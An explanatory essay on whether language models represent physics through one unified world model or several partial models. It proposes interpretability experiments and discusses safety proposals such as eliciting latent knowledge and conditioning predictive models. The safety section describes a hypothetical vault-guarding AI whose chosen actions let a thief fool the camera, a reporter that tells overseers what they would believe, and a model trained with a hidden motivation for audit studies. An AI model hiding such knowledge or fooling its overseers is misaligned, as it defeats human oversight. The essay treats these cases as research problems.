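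The correct answer is known, at least for simple cases. The electric field of a charge spreads out over the surface of a sphere, and in a space with $d$ dimensions that surface grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$. The field therefore weakens as

$$E\propto\frac{1}{r^{\,d-1}}$$

Doubling the distance from a charge cuts its electric field to a quarter in three dimensions and to a sixty-fourth in seven. A magnetic field needs one number for every pair of axes, which means three in our space and 21 in seven dimensions, so the textbook's diagrams can no longer show it as an arrow.

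A model that treats the laws as general principles should carry these changes through the chapter, while one with a partial model of ordinary electromagnetism should perhaps correct the first formula and then go back to three-dimensional ones. Textbooks write magnetic laws using the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors, and seven is the only number of dimensions besides three that has a version of it. A model that follows the form of the equations without their meaning could therefore copy the standard formulas and get equations that look right but don't treat all directions alike.

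Success would be hard to interpret, though. Physicists have written about spaces with extra dimensions, so the answer may be in the model's training data. Even if it isn't, a correct continuation of the chapter would show that the model has learned physics as a subject and can reason about it, which doesn't require simulating anything. A science-fiction continuation would be equally ambiguous, since most text about life in seven dimensions is science fiction. No one seems to have published a result for this test.

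Invented laws avoid the first difficulty, and cellular automata supply many of them. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, half of the 262,144 rules were for training and half for testing, so a network had to work out each new rule from eight frames. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) goes further by hiding part of a rule. In one example, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are 1, and otherwise 0. If the training data never show what follows 101, a network that copies the answer from similar cases will get it wrong. The right answer is 0, but changing any one of the three cells gives 001, 111 or 100, which all lead to 1. A network can still learn the right answer indirectly, because a wrong guess causes errors in later rows, which training penalises.

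A proposed version of this test in ordinary language would put the invented law into a story. The story might say that everything falls at a steady two metres per second from the moment someone lets go. A mug dropped from a roof would then land no harder than one dropped from a table, and a hammer dropped from higher up would drive a nail no deeper. The model should predict these consequences without being asked about physics. Running the test with and without written reasoning would separate what the model can work out from what it represents as it reads.

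### Changing gravity in every domain at once

None of these tests directly shows whether a language model uses one law of gravity or a separate rule for each domain. To find out, researchers could change the model's internal representation of gravity while it reads about one kind of situation, then make the same change while it reads about others. This would extend the reuse test for the energy of a pendulum.

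The researchers would first collect passages about sport in which the strength of gravity varies, and look for a direction in the activations that changes the predicted outcomes correctly. They would then apply the same change to passages about cooking and engineering without adjusting it. If gravity falls to half its normal strength, the correct changes are:

| Situation | Normal gravity | Half gravity |
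|---|---|---|
| A ball kicked at 20 m/s and 45°, ignoring air resistance | Travels 41 m | Travels 82 m |
| A pancake tossed straight up at 3 m/s | Returns after 0.61 s | Returns after 1.22 s |
| A pendulum one metre long | Swings back and forth in 2.0 s | Takes 2.8 s |
| A cable holding a 100 kg load | Pulls with 980 N | Pulls with 490 N |

The sizes of the changes matter as well as their directions. Two of these quantities double, one rises by about 40% and one falls by half. An edit that makes every number bigger, or makes the model more likely to write about astronauts, can't produce this pattern. The researchers should also include quantities that don't depend on gravity, such as the melting point of chocolate, and check that they stay the same.

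If the pancake, the pendulum and the cable all changed correctly after an edit found using only sport examples, that would be very good evidence for a shared physical variable. If only sport changed, separate partial models would be the most likely explanation. A model might also get the directions of the changes right but their sizes wrong, which would suggest a shared everyday idea that things are "lighter". In every case, the researchers should limit the edit to something simple, because a flexible enough mapping can make almost any network appear to follow almost any rule.

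A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one, because the model might use one law but represent gravity differently in each kind of passage, or store it in several places so that editing one has little effect. To find out how often the method misses a shared law, researchers could first test it on small networks. They could train one network on falls, springs and pendulums from many simulated planets, each with its own gravity, and another on data in which each domain has an unrelated constant. Only the first network would benefit from sharing a representation of gravity across domains. The method should distinguish the two networks before anyone relies on it for a language model. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on either small networks or a language model.

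Researchers could also fine-tune a model on a few examples of altered gravity in sport and see what changes outside sport. This proposed test is similar to the previous one but would need fewer resources. It resembles the inductive bias probe and shares its drawback that fine-tuning may change what the researchers want to measure.

### A system that has read nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, whose finished equations Einstein published in November 1915. Researchers have begun to train language models only on old text. The experiment would be an excellent test of scientific discovery, but it would reveal little about how detailed a model's picture of the world is.

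Almost nothing people had observed by 1911 required general relativity to explain it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, describes only one known anomaly, the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity acts equally on all masses. Newton's theory predicted the observations almost perfectly, so training a system to predict them would hardly have favored a different theory.

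Einstein's reasons were mostly conceptual. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which didn't fit with electromagnetism or special relativity. In 1907 he realised that acceleration feels like gravity, and he spent the next eight years looking for equations that fitted this idea. Zahavy notes that in 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

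Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations if someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions, but claims that such models are "structurally incapable" of inventing those assumptions. The second claim looks too strong. Zahavy counts AI's verified solutions to open research questions as deduction, but finding a new proof can also take new ideas. Zahavy's distinction still matters for the design of the test, because Einstein had already published the idea about acceleration and gravity by 1911. A system with a 1911 cut-off would therefore start with one of the most important assumptions, while a 1906 cut-off would make the test much harder.

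Deriving general relativity would show that the system can discover a physical theory, but not that it represents atoms. The theory's equations relate the curvature of space and time to energy and matter, and Einstein developed them using thought experiments and geometry, not by calculating the states of individual particles. A system could derive the theory through thousands of pages of written reasoning and still represent a falling mug in a story only as "fragile, falling". A perfect simulator of Newtonian atoms could also fail to derive the theory, because nothing in its simulation would require curved space.

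A success could be meaningless if later knowledge leaked into the training text or the prompt. A 1905 book may have a preface from 1950, and a digital archive may list the wrong date for a text. The prompt could also give the answer away, for example if the experimenter asks for a theory of gravity based on curved geometry. A failure would also be ambiguous, because a system limited to old text has far less to learn from than current systems do.

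Researchers could learn more about the level of detail by removing every mention of one physical effect from a model's training data but keeping the laws that imply it. For example, they could remove all text about liquid-filled tins beating frozen ones down a ramp, and about similar races, but leave the textbooks on rotation. If the race then came up in a story and the trained model still predicted that the liquid-filled tin would win, without writing out any reasoning, it would have connected a general law to an everyday event that its training data never described. This test is also a proposal, but it would be much easier to repeat than the 1911 test because researchers could remove hundreds of different effects at once and train a single model.

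### Whether partial models merge as networks grow

A supporter of the physics-level view can accept that today's models are collections of partial models and still expect them to merge as models grow. This prediction is testable, at least for models that researchers can examine. Some developers release families of models that trained on the same text in the same order and differ only in size. Researchers could run the gravity edit on each member of such a family and calculate

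$$s=\frac{\text{share of the correct change in other domains}}{\text{share of the correct change in the edited domain}}$$

If an edit found in sport produces 80% of the correct change in sport and 20% in cooking and engineering, $s$ is 0.25. A score near 0 means separate models, and a score near 1 means a shared law. On the physics-level view, $s$ should rise with model size. On the partial-models view, it could stay flat or even fall, because a larger network has more room for separate rules. The score could also jump suddenly, since the networks in Finzi and colleagues' experiment changed abruptly when they had enough computation to apply the exact rule.

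Larger models might also compute differently because they have more layers. If Burtsev's trend of about three layers per step continued, a 100-layer network could compute around 30 steps of a simple automaton in one forward pass. It could then do a rollout in cases where a smaller network had to use a shortcut.

This comparison should use only situations that every model in the family predicts well without the edit, because larger models predict better in general. Researchers should also repeat the training several times if possible, since chance can affect the results more than size does. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, standard transformers with two, four, six and eight layers made completely correct predictions for unfamiliar rules 26%, 86%, 37% and 53% of the time, respectively. At each of the two largest sizes, one training run in three never learned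 to use the evidence. Someone who tested only the four-layer and six-layer networks would have concluded that larger networks are worse at finding laws.

### What is feasible, and which experiments to run first

The people best placed to run these experiments have become less optimistic about explaining networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That goal had proven difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

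Others are more hopeful. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, an old language model. He estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others.

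Showing that a language model contains no atom-level state anywhere would require something close to a complete account of its computation, but showing that it uses one gravity variable in three domains requires finding only that variable. The most useful experiments here are all of the second kind, so they remain feasible. However, they need access to activations, which outsiders have only for open models, and the most capable models may work differently from those. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model does more of its reasoning in activations that only its developer can inspect.

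The experiments differ a lot in how much they would tell us. This ranking assumes that each one works and gives a clear result:

| Rank | Experiment | What it would settle | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change gravity across domains | Whether a language model uses one law or several | Untried |
| 2 | Game of Life at two levels | Whether text about objects leads a network to the level below | Many studies of cells, none of this comparison |
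| 3 | Repeat the gravity edit at several sizes | Whether partial models merge | Untried |
| 4 | Matched descriptions | Which variables affect a prediction | Tried on visual prediction |
| 5 | Altered laws | How far a model can carry a new law | Tried on automata |
| 6 | The 1911 test | Whether AI can discover a theory of physics | Early models of old text |

The gravity edit ranks first because it tests the main disagreement in a real language model. The Game of Life is a close second, and it is the better place to start because it needs only small networks, the correct answer is available at both levels, and a failure would use up only a few days of computing. Matched descriptions are even easier to run, since anyone can compare probabilities from an open model, but a language model could pass by using several good partial models. The 1911 test would be by far the most impressive of the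 six if it succeeded, and it ranks last only because it answers a different question.

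## What the answer changes for AI safety

Several plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on how a model represents the world. One is to read the model's representations and check them against what people can see. Another is to have the model make predictions about carefully chosen situations.

### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, is a network trained to predict what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The AI searches through many series and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Suppose it finds a series that lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video looks good, so the AI carries out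 those actions.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably had to represent the theft and the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report facts like these, which it represents but which don't show up in its predictions.

An obvious approach is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" But people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well in those situations. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and the training data contain no such cases.

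The level of detail at which the predictor models the world affects whether training is likely to produce a translator or a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. That model stays the same size whatever the predictor is like, but the translator gets more complicated with every layer of description, such as solid objects, molecules, atoms and fields, between the predictor's variables and human concepts. If the predictor works at a low enough level, the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

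### Finding "diamond" among atoms

A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding a familiar concept in a model whose ontology differs from ours. The LessWrong page *Ontology identification* explains the problem using the example of an AI that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible.

Diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the AI's model lists each atom's type number, which is 6 for carbon, and the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the 6s that are bonded to four other 6s. But if the AI learns nuclear physics and starts to represent nuclei and electrons instead, the list has no 6s left and the count falls to zero, although the diamonds are still there. Someone has to change the program to recognize carbon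 as a nucleus with six protons, and decide whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon.

A trained network is harder to work with than this list, because nobody chose its format. Even if it contained a perfect simulation of every atom in the vault, researchers might not know which numbers stood for carbon.

*Ontology identification* suggests that a realistic AI would instead have a map of the world with several levels, and would reason about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. Christiano and colleagues also consider a model that represents only atoms unlikely, though useful as a mental picture. They worry far more about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts.

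The partial-models view makes one part of the problem easier, because a partial model of burglaries probably has a variable for where the valuables are, and that variable is probably close to the human concept. But the network may have other variables for what cameras show and what jewellers sell, and the three may be inconsistent. A reporter trained to read one of them could describe it accurately and miss a theft that only another one reflects. The predictor might even have predicted the video from a rule about screens and cameras without representing the diamond's location, in which case it would have no knowledge of the theft to elicit.

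### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives some reason for optimism. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic, explains the hypothesis as the claim that some ways of summarising the world are so useful for prediction that many kinds of learner will settle on them. If "diamond" is one of these summaries, a capable model should contain something close to it, whatever else it represents.

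Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for concepts that meet two conditions. Their main example is the temperature of a gas, but well-stirred coffee works too. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the complete states of two spoonfuls from the same mug, and let $\Lambda$ be the temperature. The conditions are

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

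The first condition is that, given the temperature, the molecules in one spoonful provide no further information about those in the other. The second is that either spoonful is enough to work out the temperature. Real coffee meets both conditions only approximately, but the theorem allows for small errors.

Suppose a second learner makes the same predictions about the spoonfuls, using its own variables that account for everything the spoonfuls have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the temperature must be a function of those variables, whatever they are. For example, if the second learner tracks every molecule, someone could calculate the temperature from the molecules. They also prove that this is guaranteed only for concepts that meet both conditions.

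The theorem therefore applies on the physics-level view too, but it is of limited help with the vault. It guarantees that a translation exists, but doesn't show how complicated the translation is or how to find it. It also requires both learners to make the same predictions, but a person fooled by the screen and a predictor that represents the theft would disagree about what someone would find on opening the vault. On the partial-models view, a further assumption may fail, because the network may have no variables that account for the connection between the camera's picture and the vault's contents.

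The hypothesis also includes a broader claim about what learners do in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concepts. They also cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which found that networks represent things in more similar ways as they get larger, even when some learn from images and others from text.

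More recent work has made the evidence from networks less clear. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling which items they compared and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall structure largely disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend, so whether networks share an overall structure remains open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.86 on one common measure compared with 0.61. Some of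 the similarity between models must therefore come from their design, not from anything they learned about the world.

Even if two networks placed the same concepts near each other, that wouldn't be enough for the vault problem, because both could place diamonds near rubies and still differ completely in how they represent whether a particular diamond is gone.

Other critics argue that the choice of which details to ignore depends on the observer's purposes. A jeweller cares whether a diamond came from a mine or a laboratory, but someone who makes drill bits doesn't. This objection seems weakest for concepts like temperature and strongest for those tied to human interests, which include many of the concepts that matter most for safety, such as harm and consent.

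### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have started to translate activations directly into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains two extra copies of a language model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

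In one test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation. An auditor with this tool identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it. But the tool's descriptions sometimes include details not in the text the model was reading, and Anthropic warns that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way and would be harder to check.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tools of this kind may also reconstruct the original text and infer an explanation from it. This is much like the human simulator. If a story says that someone has just poured the coffee, the tool could report "hot coffee" whether or not the model represented the temperature.

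If a model represented a scene by the positions and speeds of thousands of small parts, a description of a few hundred words could not capture them. An activation rebuilt from that description would match the original poorly, so researchers would at least know that something was missing. Partial models that use everyday variables should be much easier to put into words, but an accurate description of one could make researchers think they had seen everything the network represents about the situation.

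### Asking a predictor about a different world

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues look for a safe way to use a predictor whose latent knowledge nobody can read. They propose giving the model text that implies a particular situation and using its prediction of what comes next. Their main example is AI safety research. If the prompt looks like the start of an excellent paper by careful human researchers, a good enough predictor should continue with an excellent paper.

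The method can only condition on observations. Including a news report that the diamond is safe in the prompt doesn't make the diamond safe in the world the model predicts. The model has to infer which circumstances, including earlier ones, would have produced the text. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly already there today.

In an early experiment, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it generated text saying that the report contained a full solution. The model had adjusted its prediction to the supposed author, but the text it produced was too general to be useful.

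Serious uses would require the model to infer many more consequences of a condition in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a paper from 2050, in a world where people still do all the research because advanced AI was banned in 2030. A model with one connected picture of the world should infer that the authors had less computing help, that some fields developed more slowly, and that no AI produced the results they cite. A model with separate partial models might get the date and academic style right, then cite a theorem that an AI proved in 2041. The reader might not notice this mistake if it were buried in an argument. Worse, researchers might have added the ban to make sure the model was predicting what people would write, and they would have no obvious sign that it had failed.

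Hubinger and colleagues found a small example of this when they asked another early model whether newspaper excerpts with various dates were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022, so the date had some effect. But it accepted an article dated July about snow in New York, and one about success in the midterm elections dated to a year without midterms. It apparently didn't connect the date with the seasons or the electoral calendar.

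*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes similar failures after researchers edited facts stored in a language model. When they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. Both results come from old models. Editing a stored fact is also a harder test than stating the new fact in a prompt, because the model can refer to the prompt in the rest of its computation.

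According to the essay, more capable systems are still likely to develop a unified world model, because domains affect one another. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep the two skills separate until someone argues with it during a game. Then the argument may explain a careless move, and the move may show that the person is upset. This is a good reason to expect connections between domains that text often combines, but a weaker reason to expect them in worlds that nobody has written about, which matter most for this strategy.

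A fully connected model would bring its own danger. If it is asked to predict a complete solution to AI alignment written today, which is very unlikely to exist, it may infer that something strange produced the solution, such as a malicious AI, and predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want prompts that make a human author likely. As a model gets better at drawing out consequences, its predictions become more useful, but people have to choose their prompts more carefully.

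It is also unclear how far the strategy applies to current chatbots, because developers train them to do more than predict text. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether a model still works as a predictor after such training.

### People inside predictions

Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning a model on a researcher starting a project, then having it predict the outcome a year later. To do this well, the model has to predict the researcher's state of mind during that year. Some people worry that a sufficiently detailed prediction of a person would itself be a mind that could suffer and would end when the computation stopped.

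The level of detail in a simulation of a person affects whether we have reason to think it has experiences. A network that writes "I'm frightened" because those words often follow "the lights went out" gives no reason to think that anyone is frightened. At the other extreme, an exact simulation of a person's brain would include a counterpart of everything that happens in the real one. Anyone who believes that a mind depends on what a brain does, not on what it is made of, would have to take seriously the idea that this simulation has experiences.

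Current models can't simulate people neuron by neuron in a forward pass. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Updating each connection once, with a single operation, would take as much arithmetic as 500 forward passes of a network with 100 billion active parameters. Simulating one second in millisecond steps would take half a million passes.

However, a mind might not require that much physical detail. If what matters is how memories, beliefs and feelings affect one another, a good partial model of psychology could include all of these without representing any neurons. So if a network holds only partial models, it is less likely to simulate a whole person, but it could still model in detail the part of a person that may matter most.

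Even if a model simulated a person in great detail, it would still be unclear whether the simulated person was conscious. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains, and that a simulated brain would not feel pain, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone wet. It may also matter how the model reaches its prediction. A network can predict that a widower will cry at the funeral without anything like grief occurring in it, just as it can calculate how fast a mug will land without simulating the fall. And since a prompt usually fits many possible authors, the prediction may combine rough guesses about thousands of people instead of simulating any one of them.

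According to *Ontology identification*, people could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much its interests should count, because the concept of a person developed for whole human beings. The same could happen with a researcher whom a language model predicts. Experiments could show which variables the model uses and whether it steps them forward in time, but people would still have to decide whether those variables amount to a person.
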